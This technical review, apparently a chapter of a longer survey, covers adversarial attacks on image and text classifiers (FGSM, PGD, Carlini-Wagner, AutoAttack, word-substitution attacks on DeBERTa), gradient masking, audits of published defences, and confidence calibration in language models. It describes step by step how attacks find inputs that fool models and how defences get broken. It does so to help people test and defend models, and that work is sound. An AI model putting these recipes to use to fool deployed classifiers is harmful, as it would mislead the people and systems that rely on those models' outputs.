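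That average may include reviews where the attack failed to change the prediction or the model was already wrong. Even if the model were 100% confident on all of those, its confidence on the reviews whose predictions changed would average about 80%. With two classes, confidence in the predicted class cannot fall below 50%, so a single substitution often moves a prediction well past the decision boundary.

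Some substitutions change the correct label as well as the prediction. "Odd" is a dictionary synonym of "funny", but "an odd film" is no longer clear praise. The test still scores the altered review against its original label, so a prediction that matches the new meaning counts as an error. If the correct label had also changed for one in ten of the reviews with changed predictions, true accuracy under PWWS would be about 27% instead of 20%, and the gap between confidence and accuracy would shrink from 66 to 59 points. People have to reread a sample of the altered texts to find out how often this happens, since an automatic similarity score may have let the bad substitutions through.

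Miscalibration can also make a model look harder to attack than it is. Raina and colleagues took the same DeBERTa model and divided its logits by a very small temperature, which pushed its average confidence to 99.98%. Accuracy under four standard attacks rose sharply:

| Attack | What it changes | Accuracy, original model | Accuracy, confidence pushed to 99.98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | Words | 31.4 | 37.7 |
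| TextFooler | Words | 17.8 | 54.4 |
| PWWS | Words | 20.4 | 59.3 |
| DeepWordBug | Characters | 20.1 | 65.6 |

None of this improvement is real, because temperature scaling never changes which class scores highest. The overconfident model therefore misclassifies every altered review that the original model misclassifies. The attacks fail to find those reviews because their search relies on changes in the predicted probability, which hardly moves from 99.98% whichever word is changed.

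Developers can produce this effect by accident. One training method meant to increase robustness gave DeBERTa a mean confidence of 99.97% and an accuracy of 61.1% under the PWWS attack. Raina and colleagues traced the overconfidence to a step that rescales gradients during training. Recalibrating such models removed most of their apparent robustness. The researchers recommend adjusting a text classifier's temperature before testing it against attacks.

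### Language models that answer questions

Larger language models can act as classifiers by answering multiple-choice questions. Experimenters can measure a model's confidence by comparing the probabilities it assigns to "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the next token (a word or part of one). The model can also write its confidence as a number in its answer, such as "90%", but this number need not agree with the token probabilities.

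In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (October 2026), Xie, Tang and colleagues measured token probabilities under distribution shift. They used LoRA to fine-tune Llama3-8B on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. They then tested it on ARC-Challenge, which has harder questions of the same kind, on SciQ, another set of science questions, and on CommonsenseQA (CSQA), which asks about everyday situations. The fourth column is the sum of accuracy and ECE, which equals the mean confidence if all of the calibration error is overconfidence.

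| Test set | Accuracy | ECE | Implied mean confidence | ECE after fine-tuning on this dataset instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (no shift) | 92.8 | 6.5 | 99.4 | 6.5 |
| SciQ | 92.4 | 6.7 | 99.2 | 6.4 |
| ARC-Challenge | 79.8 | 18.3 | 98.1 | 17.2 |
| CSQA | 72.1 | 25.4 | 97.5 | – |

Shift explains only about one point of the rise in ECE from 6.5% on ARC-Easy to 18.3% on ARC-Challenge, since a model fine-tuned on ARC-Challenge itself had an ECE of 17.2% there. On SciQ, shift added 0.3 points. The model seems to be almost certain of every answer, which makes its ECE nearly equal to its error rate, and harder questions raise both. There is no such comparison for CSQA, so its ECE of 25.4% may also be mostly due to difficulty.

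Xie and colleagues found the same pattern during fine-tuning as Chen and colleagues. When they fine-tuned Llama3-8B on SciQ, its accuracy rose only from 93.0% to 93.4% between an early and a late stage, while ECE rose from 2.8% to 6.3%. Their remedy keeps a frozen copy of the model from before or early in fine-tuning and penalises later versions for departing from its predictions and from the class structure in its features. When they fine-tuned on ARC-Easy, this method reduced ECE to 9.3% on ARC-Challenge, 2.5% on SciQ and 12.5% on CSQA, though accuracy on ARC-Challenge fell by about two points. Label smoothing, which had helped RoBERTa so much on HellaSWAG, slightly raised ECE on ARC-Challenge, to 18.7%.

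Calibration also depends on the training that follows pretraining. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) reports more than 650 evaluations of how well models' confidence in an answer's meaning, rather than its exact wording, matches their accuracy. Models that had only been pretrained were well calibrated, including some with a billion parameters or fewer. The pretrained version of Mistral-7B and a version fine-tuned on example responses were better calibrated than a third version, which had also gone through direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a model to favour the responses people prefer. The paper attributes this difference to the training objectives, because the first two versions were trained on proper scoring rules and DPO is not one. It also found that having a model reason step by step before answering can disrupt calibration.

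Stated confidence barely varies, which is a problem of its own. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) tested several families of small models on ARC and on TruthfulQA, whose wrong options reflect common misconceptions. The median stated confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 for every model on both tasks. Larger models had lower ECE only because their accuracy rose towards their stated confidence, which stayed the same.

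A temperature that corrects stated confidence on one task does not correct it on another. The best temperature for Qwen2.5-7B was 0.97 on ARC and 8.94 on TruthfulQA. If the temperature divides the log-odds of the stated confidence, the ARC temperature leaves a confidence of 0.95 almost unchanged, while the TruthfulQA temperature lowers it to about 0.58. For Gemma3-4B, the best temperatures were 3.24 on ARC and 57.8 on TruthfulQA, and the TruthfulQA temperature changes nearly any stated confidence to roughly 0.5.

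Training a model to report its confidence may carry over better. *CALIBER* (2026) trains models on mathematics problems to state their confidence before and after reasoning. On two question sets from other fields, GPQA and TriviaQA, both sizes of model had lower ECE than the best alternative that reports a single confidence. Their confidences still did not fully match their accuracy on these sets. The paper treats a third set, SimpleQA, separately as a more extreme shift.

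## How adversarial inputs are made, and how confident models are on them

Pixel values, unlike words, can change by tiny amounts, so an attacker who has an image classifier's weights can use the gradient of the loss with respect to the image to calculate which changes will raise the loss most. The attacker keeps the weights fixed, whereas training uses gradients to change the weights and lower the loss.

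### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the simplest attack of this kind, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Write J(x) for the loss on image x with its true label, and g for the gradient, so that gᵢ is the rate at which the loss rises as pixel i gets brighter. For a small change δ, the loss is roughly linear:

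J(x + δ) ≈ J(x) + g₁δ₁ + … + g_dδ_d

Suppose the attacker may change each pixel by at most ε, which is a maximum-norm budget. Each term in the sum can then be maximised separately. The term gᵢδᵢ is largest when δᵢ is +ε for a positive gᵢ and −ε for a negative one, so the best change is

δ = ε · sign(g)

This raises the approximate loss by ε(|g₁| + … + |g_d|). Every pixel changes by the full ε, and the small effects add up. Goodfellow and his co-authors argued that adversarial inputs arise because networks behave too much like linear functions, whose output can change a great deal when many inputs each change slightly. Researchers had previously blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks.

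The method is exact for logistic regression, a linear classifier for two classes. It computes z, the difference between the two classes' logits, and gives the first class a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Suppose the image has 784 pixels, like an MNIST digit, every weight is +0.1 or −0.1, and ε is 0.05 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. The clean image has z = 2 in favour of the right class, so the classifier is right with 88% confidence. The worst change lowers z by 784 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 3.92, to −1.92, and the classifier is then wrong with 87% confidence.

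Random changes of the same size have almost no effect. If each pixel moves up or down by 0.05 at random, the 784 contributions of ±0.005 mostly cancel, and the change in z has a standard deviation of only 0.005 × √784 = 0.14. In 95% of cases the confidence stays between about 85% and 91%. The prediction would change only if z moved by more than 14 standard deviations. Random changes would typically move z by 3.92 only if each pixel changed by 1.4, which is more than the whole range from black to white.

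Noise and attacks therefore test different things. A noise test averages over directions, and an attack looks for the worst one. Suppose this classifier gives every clean image a confidence of 88% and is right on 88% of them:

| Images | Accuracy | Mean confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 88% | 88% | 0 |
| Each pixel moved ±0.05 at random | 88% | 88% | about 0.01 |
| Each pixel moved ±0.05 by FGSM | 0% | 89% | 0.89 |

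The attack makes every correct prediction wrong, with 87% confidence, and raises confidence in the predictions that were already wrong to 99.7%. Mean confidence barely changes, so monitoring it would not reveal the attack. With a slightly larger budget of 0.06, z would fall from 2 to −2.70, and the classifier would be more confident in the wrong answer (94%) than it had been in the right one.

An attacker's advantage over random changes grows with the size of the image. With equal weights, the worst change is √d times the standard deviation of a random change, where d is the number of values in the image. This factor is 28 for an MNIST digit and about 388 for a 224 × 224 pixel colour photograph.

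### Repeating the step

In a deep network the gradient changes as the image changes, so the best direction at the start may be a poor one halfway. Iterative FGSM deals with this by taking several smaller steps. Projected gradient descent (PGD) has the same core, and Lu, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP*, write its update as

x_{t+1} = Π( x_t + α · sign(∇J(x_t)) )

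where α is the step size and Π returns the image to the permitted region. In practice the attacker does the following:

1. Start from the original image or, as is usual with PGD, from a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient at the current image.
3. Move every pixel by α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If a pixel is now more than ε from its original value, set it to the nearest permitted value.
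5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.

If a pixel has an original brightness of 100 out of 255 and the budget is 8, FGSM raises it to 108 in one step. PGD with a step size of 2 raises it to 102, 104, 106 and then 108, and holds it there for as long as more brightness would raise the loss. If changes to the other pixels mean that more brightness now lowers the loss, the next step takes the pixel back to 106.

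PGD in this form keeps raising the loss after the model's first wrong prediction. This pushes the probability of the true class towards zero, so the model's errors tend to be confident.

### Looking for the smallest change

FGSM and PGD fix the budget and maximise the loss. One can also fix the outcome, a chosen wrong class t, and look for the smallest change that produces it. Szegedy and colleagues did this in the work that first described adversarial inputs, by minimising a weighted sum of the squared distance and the loss for class t. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, kept this form but tried many alternatives to the loss. Their best-known attack works with the logits z of the altered image and minimises

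‖δ‖₂² + c · max( max_{i≠t} zᵢ − z_t, −κ )

The second term falls until class t leads every other class by κ, then stays constant, leaving only the distance to reduce. The weight c balances the two terms. If c is too small, the attack fails, and if it is too large, the change is bigger than necessary, so the attacker repeats the optimisation with different values of c and keeps the smallest change that worked.

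Carlini and Wagner designed attacks for three measures of distance: the Euclidean norm, the maximum norm and the number of pixels changed. The attacks succeeded on every image against defensive distillation, which had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. On ImageNet, Carlini and Wagner could make one network misclassify photographs by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

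The value of κ largely determines how confident the errors are. At κ = 0 the attack ends at the boundary, where the target class has barely the highest score, so a two-class model would have a confidence of about 50%. At κ = 5 its confidence would be at least 99.3%, and a ten-class model's would be at least 94%. An ECE measured on Carlini-Wagner images is therefore hard to interpret without the value of κ. The attack's name is also ambiguous, because many later papers use it for a fixed-budget attack with the logit gap as its loss. Lu and colleagues appear to do this, since they report results for "CW" at stated values of ε.

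### Attacks by query, and AutoAttack

All the attacks so far assume a white-box attacker, who knows the network's weights. A black-box attacker can only submit images and read the output. They can train a substitute model and attack that, since the resulting images may also fool the real one, or they can search by trial and error. Square Attack, which searches without gradients, changes randomly placed square patches of the image within the budget. It keeps a change if the output scores get worse for the true class, and stops when the prediction changes or the query limit is reached. Other query attacks need only the predicted label.

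AutoAttack combines both kinds. It is the standard test in RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended image classifiers that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, set up because many published defences had reported far too high a robust accuracy. AutoAttack runs four attacks in order:

- PGD with automatic step sizes, using the ordinary training loss.
- The same, using a loss based on ratios of logit differences, which stays the same if all logits are multiplied by a constant. Extreme confidence of the kind that protected Raina and colleagues' text model therefore gives no protection here.
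- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong class.
- Square Attack.

AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence, each only on the images that the earlier ones failed on, and counts an image as robust if all four fail. Testing one large CIFAR-10 model took 11.8 hours on a single graphics processor. Weaker models take less time because the early attacks succeed on most of their images. AutoAttack prints a warning if Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points after the gradient attacks, since a search without gradients should not do better than one with them.

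| Attack | What it optimises | Access | When it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Linear approximation of the loss | Weights | After one step |
| Iterative FGSM, PGD | The loss, within a budget | Weights | After a fixed number of steps |
| Carlini-Wagner | Size of the change plus a logit gap | Weights | After the search over c |
| Square Attack | Output scores, within a budget | Outputs only | At the first error, or when queries run out |
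| AutoAttack | Four objectives in turn | Weights and outputs | For each image, once one attack succeeds |

AutoAttack is designed to test whether an error exists within the perturbation budget, not to measure how confident the model can be when it is wrong. FAB and Square Attack tend to end near the decision boundary, where confidence is low. A model's confidence on a set of AutoAttack images therefore depends partly on which of the four attacks succeeded on each image.

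### The first confidence figures

Goodfellow and colleagues reported confidence as well as error rates. Their figures, all measured on inputs made with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), are still the best-known evidence that networks are confidently wrong on adversarial inputs.

| Model and data | ε | Error rate | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression, MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
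| Maxout network, MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

Softmax regression is a linear classifier, and a maxout network is a deep classifier whose units output the largest of several linear functions. The maxout network made somewhat fewer errors on the digits but was much more confident in them. If the average confidences are for the misclassified images, ECE was at least 0.79 for softmax regression and 0.77 for the maxout network.

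These figures come from early work. The MNIST budget of 0.25 is a quarter of the range from black to white, about eight times the 8/255 now usual on CIFAR-10. Goodfellow's team defended it by arguing that nearly all MNIST pixels are black or white, so people can still read the altered digits. Their CIFAR-10 budget is on a different scale because they had preprocessed those images to have a standard deviation of roughly 0.5.

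### Training on attacked images

The same paper proposed a defence, adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked images with their correct labels. The training loss is an average of the loss on the clean image and on its FGSM version:

½ J(x) + ½ J(x + ε · sign(g))

Adversarial training recomputes the attacked images as the weights change, so the network always trains on attacks against its current weights. Goodfellow and his co-authors found that this reduced a maxout network's error rate under FGSM on MNIST from 89.4% to 17.9%, but its average confidence on the remaining errors was still 81.4%.

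That last figure is weaker evidence of miscalibration than it seems. A classifier that gave every attacked image a confidence of 82.1% and was right on 82.1% of them would be perfectly calibrated, yet its confidence on its errors would also be 82.1%. Based on the published numbers, the adversarially trained network's mean confidence was at most 15 percentage points above its accuracy, while the original network's was at least 77 points above.

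Training on random noise did not protect networks as well as training on attacked images. Goodfellow's team trained two control networks on digits with random noise of the same maximum size as the attack. Under FGSM, one had an error rate of 86.2% with 97.3% confidence and the other 90.4% with 97.8%, about the same as with no defence. This fits the logistic example, since random changes rarely point in a harmful direction, so the network learns little about that direction from them.

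The researchers also tested each network on adversarial images made by attacking the other. The adversarially trained network misclassified 19.6% of the images made on the original network, and the original network misclassified 40.9% of those made on the adversarially trained one. Because adversarial inputs transfer between models, an attacker can make them using a substitute model. Oddly, the adversarially trained network had a slightly higher error rate on the transferred images than on images made with full knowledge of its weights (17.9%). That pattern can be a sign of gradient masking, in which a defence makes the gradients less useful to an attacker without removing the errors.

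Adversarial training now mostly uses PGD. The network learns weights that minimise the average of

max J(x + δ) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

and a few steps of PGD stand in for the exact maximum, which is too expensive to compute. In 2021 the best entries on RobustBench were still variants of this method with additions such as extra training data. The leading CIFAR-10 model was right on 92.2% of clean images and 66.6% of attacked ones. An ordinary network scored 94.8% and 0%.

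### Why adversarial training should lower confidence

A network trained on adversarial images learns to match its confidence to its accuracy on those images. It is more accurate on clean images, so it should be underconfident on them.

Suppose each input is a single number. For class A the numbers follow a bell curve centred on +1, for class B they follow one centred on −1, both curves have a standard deviation of 1, and the classes are equally common. By Bayes' rule, the correct logit for class A at the value x is 2x, and ordinary training with enough data will find it. Now let an attacker move every input by 0.5 towards the other class. The centres become +0.5 and −0.5, the correct logit becomes x, and adversarial training will find that instead. Both classifiers predict A whenever x is positive, so they have the same accuracy, 84% on clean inputs and 69% on attacked ones. Their confidences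 differ. For inputs with the value 1:

| Training | Confidence | Accuracy on clean inputs | Accuracy on attacked inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88% | 88% | 73% |
| Adversarial | 73% | 88% | 73% |

Each classifier is calibrated on the kind of input it was trained on. Temperature scaling on clean data would fit a temperature of 0.5 to the adversarially trained classifier, doubling its logits. This would calibrate it on clean inputs but make it identical to the ordinary classifier, and so overconfident under attack. Real networks are less constrained, because adversarial training also changes which features they use and how accurate they are. But any classifier that gives the same confidence to clean and attacked inputs can't be calibrated on both if it is less accurate on the attacked ones.

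### What surveys of robust models found

Croce and colleagues measured the calibration of the CIFAR-10 models in RobustBench on clean images. Most models trained to resist maximum-norm attacks were underconfident, as expected from the example. Their average ECE was 21%, compared with 4% for an ordinary network. The best temperature was below 1 for most of them, and rescaling removed much of the difference, but not all. The only overconfident models were the ordinary network and one whose training maximised the distance to the decision boundary instead of using a fixed budget.

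One extreme model, with an ECE of 70% and an accuracy of 85%, raises the average. Its mean confidence must therefore have been around 15%, just above the minimum of 10% for ten classes. It normalises the features and the final weights, which limits the size of the logits.

Models trained against Euclidean attacks were mostly underconfident too, but less so. One of them had an ECE of 1.4% before rescaling, compared with 3.7% for the ordinary network.

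In *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022) took 71 robust models from RobustBench, trained an ordinary counterpart for each architecture, and recorded confidence on clean images, PGD images and Square Attack images. They use "overconfidence" in a different sense, to mean the average confidence on wrong predictions, even though their title seems to agree with Croce's results. Lowering a model's confidence on every input reduces overconfidence in this sense, even if the confidence ends up far too low.

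Their more useful result is that, under PGD, the ordinary CIFAR models were more confident when they were wrong than when they were right, so selecting high-confidence predictions would select the errors. The robust models' confidence still separated right predictions from wrong ones. On clean images and Square Attack images, the ordinary and robust models separated them about equally well.

Grabinski and colleagues conclude that robust models overfit to the kind of attack used in training. Square Attack, unlike PGD, stops at the first wrong prediction, which may also contribute.

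The paper's ECE figures need more caution:

| CIFAR-10 models | Clean | PGD | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.674 | 0.681 | 0.664 |
| Robust | 0.189 | 0.269 | 0.213 |

The robust models' clean value is close to the 21% in RobustBench. The ordinary models' value of 0.674 is hard to believe as a standard ECE, and RobustBench's 4% is more plausible. Ordinary networks classify about 95% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, so overconfidence can add at most about 0.05. The rest would have to come from extreme underconfidence, but Grabinski and colleagues report that these models were highly confident. They also write that adversarially trained models are not always better calibrated on clean data, which contradicts the table.

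Each robust model had a counterpart with the same architecture, so comparing the two also separates some effects of design from those of training. The design with normalised features had unusually low confidence with or without adversarial training, so training was not the main cause of its 70% ECE. A pooling layer that shrinks the network's internal images without distorting fine patterns seemed to help, as did activation functions with learned shapes. Models with either change had high confidence on right answers and low confidence on wrong ones, though the evidence on activation functions comes from a single model.

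### Newer results

Most of these models were small convolutional networks for CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, Grabinski and colleagues had only a handful of robust models, which were better calibrated than their ordinary counterparts on clean and attacked images. Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) did not confirm this in their survey of 326 ImageNet models, *Beyond Accuracy*, which is a separate paper from the satellite study of the same title.

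In 11 matched pairs, adversarial training cut clean accuracy from 82% to 74% and raised the share of that accuracy that remained under FGSM and PGD attacks from 12% to 52%. Calibration error on clean images rose from 0.0056 to 0.0068. These values combine ECE with adaptive calibration error, which is tiny when there are 1,000 classes, so they are not comparable with RobustBench figures. The rise was statistically weak because a difference this large would arise by chance in more than one comparison in ten. Across all 326 models, Hesse and colleagues found no significant correlation between adversarial robustness and calibration error. The ImageNet evidence therefore does not support a general claim that adversarial training improves clean calibration, and it only weakly supports a general claim that it causes harm.

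Cheng, Modi and colleagues (2025) try to correct the underconfidence during training. In *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack*, they generate inputs that expose underconfidence and add them to ordinary adversarial training, aiming to make the model both robust and calibrated.

CLIP, which classifies photographs by comparing them with short texts, has no built-in defence against attacks. Lu and colleagues tested it on 16 image collections, without task-specific training and with a budget of only 1/255. Its average accuracy was 64.5% on clean images, 3.5% under 100 steps of PGD and 0.5% under AutoAttack. On several collections the attack also raised its confidence, as the larger budget did in the logistic example, whereas blur and noise usually lower a network's confidence. On those collections, a system that refers low-confidence images to a person would refer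 fewer of the attacked images than of the clean ones.

Lu and colleagues propose a form of adversarial training for CLIP that treats its similarity scores as amounts of evidence for each class. The usual loss trains the image encoder to classify attacked images correctly. A second term penalises differences between an attacked image and its clean original, both in the total evidence and in how that evidence is divided among the classes. Softmax probabilities don't preserve the total because they depend only on the differences between logits.

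| Version of CLIP | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5% | 0.5% |
| Adversarial training, usual loss only | 43.8% | 28.7% |
| With softmax probabilities matched | 45.1% | 28.8% |
| With evidence matched | 54.2% | 30.6% |

In a harder test with a budget of 2/255, the method also had lower ECE under AutoAttack than earlier defences for CLIP. It did badly on images unlike ordinary photographs, such as the satellite images in EuroSAT, where its accuracy under AutoAttack was 2.3%, compared with 11.4% for the usual loss alone.

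Matching the evidence for attacked images to that for clean ones cannot by itself calibrate a model on both. The model with matched evidence correctly classifies 54.2% of clean images and 30.6% of attacked ones. If the matching were perfect, the model's mean confidence would be the same on both sets, so its ECE would be at least 0.118 on one of them.

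## Why single-step and gradient-based attacks make weak test sets

A successful attack proves that a classifier has a weakness, because running the altered image through the classifier reproduces the error. A failed attack doesn't show whether there is no harmful image within the budget or the search missed one. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes the resulting asymmetry, in which an attacker needs only one way past a defence but a defender must show that no attack can work.

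Robust accuracy measured with an attack is only an upper limit on worst-case accuracy, and Carlini and Wagner warn that the limit may be useless if the attack often fails. It can also be nearly exact. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) attacked a digit classifier with 50 steps of PGD from each of ten random starting points and measured an accuracy of 97.5%. The network was small enough for them to calculate its true worst-case accuracy, which was 96.8%. This calculation takes too long for networks trained on larger datasets, so testers usually don't know how close their limit is.

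A weak attack distorts calibration results too. If the classifier still gets most of the attacked images right, its confidence on them will look justified.

### Stepping over the error

FGSM follows the slope of the loss at the original image and takes one full-sized step. Suppose a two-class network's margin, the logit of the true class minus the logit of the other, varies along the attack direction as

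m(d) = 1 − 6d(1 − d)

where d is the share of the budget used. The slope at d = 0 is −6, so a straight-line approximation predicts a margin of −5 at d = 1. FGSM jumps there and finds a margin of 1, the same as at the start.

| d | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 1 | 0.46 | 0.04 | −0.26 | −0.5 | 0.04 | 1 |

The network is wrong everywhere between about d = 0.21 and d = 0.79. PGD with steps of 0.1 first reaches an error at d = 0.3 and settles at d = 0.5, the worst point.

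The two attacks produce calibration errors in opposite directions. If every image behaves like this one, the network classifies all the FGSM images correctly with 73% confidence, so it looks underconfident by 27 percentage points. It misclassifies all the PGD images with 62% confidence, so it is overconfident by 62 points.

### Label leaking and catastrophic overfitting

Training on single-step attacks tends to produce networks that resist only those attacks. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) trained an ImageNet network on an attack that takes one step towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. When each pixel could change by up to 16 out of 255, the network correctly classified 73.9% of images altered by that attack, close to its clean accuracy of 77.6%. When the attack took many small steps, accuracy fell to 1.5%,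 barely better than the 0.7% of a network with ordinary training.

When Kurakin and his co-authors trained and tested networks with FGSM, accuracy was higher on the attacked images than on the clean ones. They named this effect label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to calculate its step and alters the image in a simple, predictable way, so they believe the network learns to recognise the alteration and infer the label from it. The effect vanished when they used iterative attacks or single-step attacks that ignore the true label. They therefore advise against testing robustness with FGSM in its usual form, and suggest replacing the true label with the network's own prediction.

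The use of true labels in an attack may not fully explain label leaking. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports label leaking even when the attack did not use them. It suggests that after single-step training, a step along the original gradient can slightly lower the loss, which makes the attacked image easier to classify than the clean one.

Label leaking can also go unnoticed. When Kurakin and colleagues re-examined the adversarially trained digit classifier from Goodfellow's 2014 paper, they found 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test images. Nobody had noticed them because the attack caused so many errors on other images.

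Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, measured FGSM and PGD accuracy side by side. They trained the same wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 in three ways and attacked it with a budget of 8/255:

| Training images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under 20 steps of PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| Attacked with FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
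| Attacked with PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

Of the three networks, the one trained on FGSM images looks the most robust under FGSM but is the least robust under PGD. Testing its calibration on the FGSM images would be as misleading as testing its accuracy on them. Its accuracy there is 95.1% and confidence cannot exceed 100%, so its average confidence could be at most 4.9 points too high. On the PGD images every prediction is wrong, so the network is overconfident by the full amount of its average confidence.

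In what Wong and colleagues call catastrophic overfitting, a reasonably robust network can lose all its accuracy under PGD within a couple of passes through the training data. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) shows a run on CIFAR-10 in which this happened around the 13th pass. Accuracy under FGSM jumped at the same moment, so a developer who monitored only FGSM would have seen an improvement.

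Wong and colleagues suggest that FGSM's perturbations vary too little. FGSM changes nearly every pixel value of the original image by exactly +ε or −ε, and the network may learn to classify correctly only at those values. When they attacked networks with PGD, more of the pixel changes lay between zero and the limit in collapsed networks than in the others. This resembles the curve above, where the error appears halfway along.

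Their remedy was to start each FGSM step from a random point within the budget:

| FGSM training on CIFAR-10, budget 8/255 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Start at the original image | 85.2% | 0.0% |
| Start at a random point | 85.3% | 44.0% |
| Start at a random point, step twice the budget | 86.1% | 0.0% |

Clean accuracy does not reveal the difference. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) attributes the benefit of a random start to smaller perturbations on average, over which the linear approximation is more accurate. Doubling the step fails because it pushes the perturbations back to the limits. A random start is also less effective when the budget is larger. At 16/255, the paper measured 22.2% accuracy under PGD for this method and 30.7% for training with PGD.

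### When high confidence hides errors

An attack can also fail because the gradient is zero. For a two-class network with margin m, the loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), and its slope is −1/(1 + eᵐ). At a margin of 2 the slope is −0.12, which is enough to guide an attack. Multiplying all the logits by 100 changes no predictions, but it raises the margin to 200 and shrinks the slope to about e⁻²⁰⁰, or 10⁻⁸⁷. The smallest positive number that 32-bit arithmetic can represent is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer rounds the slope to zero. FGSM and PGD move each pixel by the sign of the gradient, and the sign of zero is zero. They therefore leave the image unchanged, even though the scaled network misclassifies every image that fooled the original.

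This is a simple case of gradient masking. Defensive distillation, a well-known defence, worked in much the same way. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, proposed the following procedure:

1. Train a network with its logits divided by a high temperature.
2. Record the probabilities it gives to each class on the training images.
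3. Train a second network of the same design, at the same temperature, to reproduce those probabilities.
4. Use the second network with the temperature set back to 1.

The last step greatly enlarges the logits that enter the softmax. Papernot and his co-authors reported that the gradients an attacker would use shrank by a factor of 10³⁰, and they used this to explain why the defence succeeded against the attacks of the time. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, July 2016) reported that the defence also withstood FGSM.

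The same month, Carlini and Wagner broke the defence in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016) by shrinking the logits again before calculating the gradient. With two other minor changes to a standard attack, they could make a distilled digit classifier output a class they chose for 96.4% of images. Their later paper broke the defence completely with stronger attacks. It also shows that adversarial images made on an unprotected network fool the distilled network too if they are made to be misclassified with high confidence, which gets around the missing gradients. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) acknowledges that attackers can evade the original defence, links this weakness to gradient masking and proposes a variant.

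The DeBERTa experiment showed that text classifiers can hide errors in the same way. Raina and colleagues undid the effect by recalibrating a copy of the overconfident model, searching for adversarial texts on the copy, and then testing the overconfident model on those texts. Under the TextFooler attack, its accuracy fell to 17.8%, the same as the original model's.

Extreme underconfidence can also disrupt an attack's search. When Raina and colleagues pushed the model's confidence down to almost exactly 50%, accuracy under the DeepWordBug attack rose from 20.1% to 32.2%. Ordinary temperature scaling barely changed this, but using the temperature that made the attack most effective lowered accuracy to 22.0%. Some gains from high temperatures are real. After recalibration, a model trained at a temperature of 200 kept 26.8% accuracy under TextFooler, compared with 18.8% for one trained at the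 usual temperature of 1.

These experiments also show that a confidence figure means little on its own. All three versions of the model predict the same class for any given text, but their average confidence on texts altered by the PWWS attack was 86.0% for the original, 99.95% for the overconfident version and 50.00004% for the underconfident one.

### Audits of published defences

To find out how common gradient masking was among new defences, Athalye and colleagues examined the nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed robustness against an attacker with full access to the network but offered no proof. Seven relied on gradient masking, and Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and one partially. They could not refute the claims of the other two, both of which used adversarial training.

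The seven defences disrupted gradients in different ways. Thermometer encoding, for instance, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, which has no useful gradient because it changes in jumps. The auditors ran the network normally but calculated gradients using a smooth approximation of the encoding. Accuracy fell from the claimed 50% to zero under the same limit on perturbation size. Combining the encoding with adversarial training had appeared to give 80% accuracy, but the new attack reduced this to 30%, lower than with adversarial training alone.

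Other defences added randomness. One switched off randomly chosen units at each prediction, and its designers had tested it only with a single gradient step. A gradient calculated from one random draw is a poor guide to the next, so the auditors averaged the gradients from ten draws at each step and reduced accuracy to zero. Another defence randomly resized and padded images. Its designers had dismissed an attack over many random choices as computationally impossible, but such an attack cut accuracy from 32.8% to zero.

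A third group of defences passed each image through a long chain of calculations, such as an image generator meant to remove the attack. Gradients through such chains can shrink to nothing or grow without limit. An attack that approximated these gradients reduced the accuracy of one defence, PixelDefend, from 46% to 9%.

Athalye and colleagues list five signs that an attack is failing because of poor gradients:

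- A single-step attack does better than an iterative one.
- An attack without access to the network's weights does better than one with access.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds errors that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger budget does not increase the attack's success.

Madry and colleagues give an example that combines two of these. An earlier paper had reported 70% accuracy under FGSM with a budget of 0.7, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Any budget above 0.5 lets an attacker turn every image into the same grey square, so no classifier could really be that accurate.

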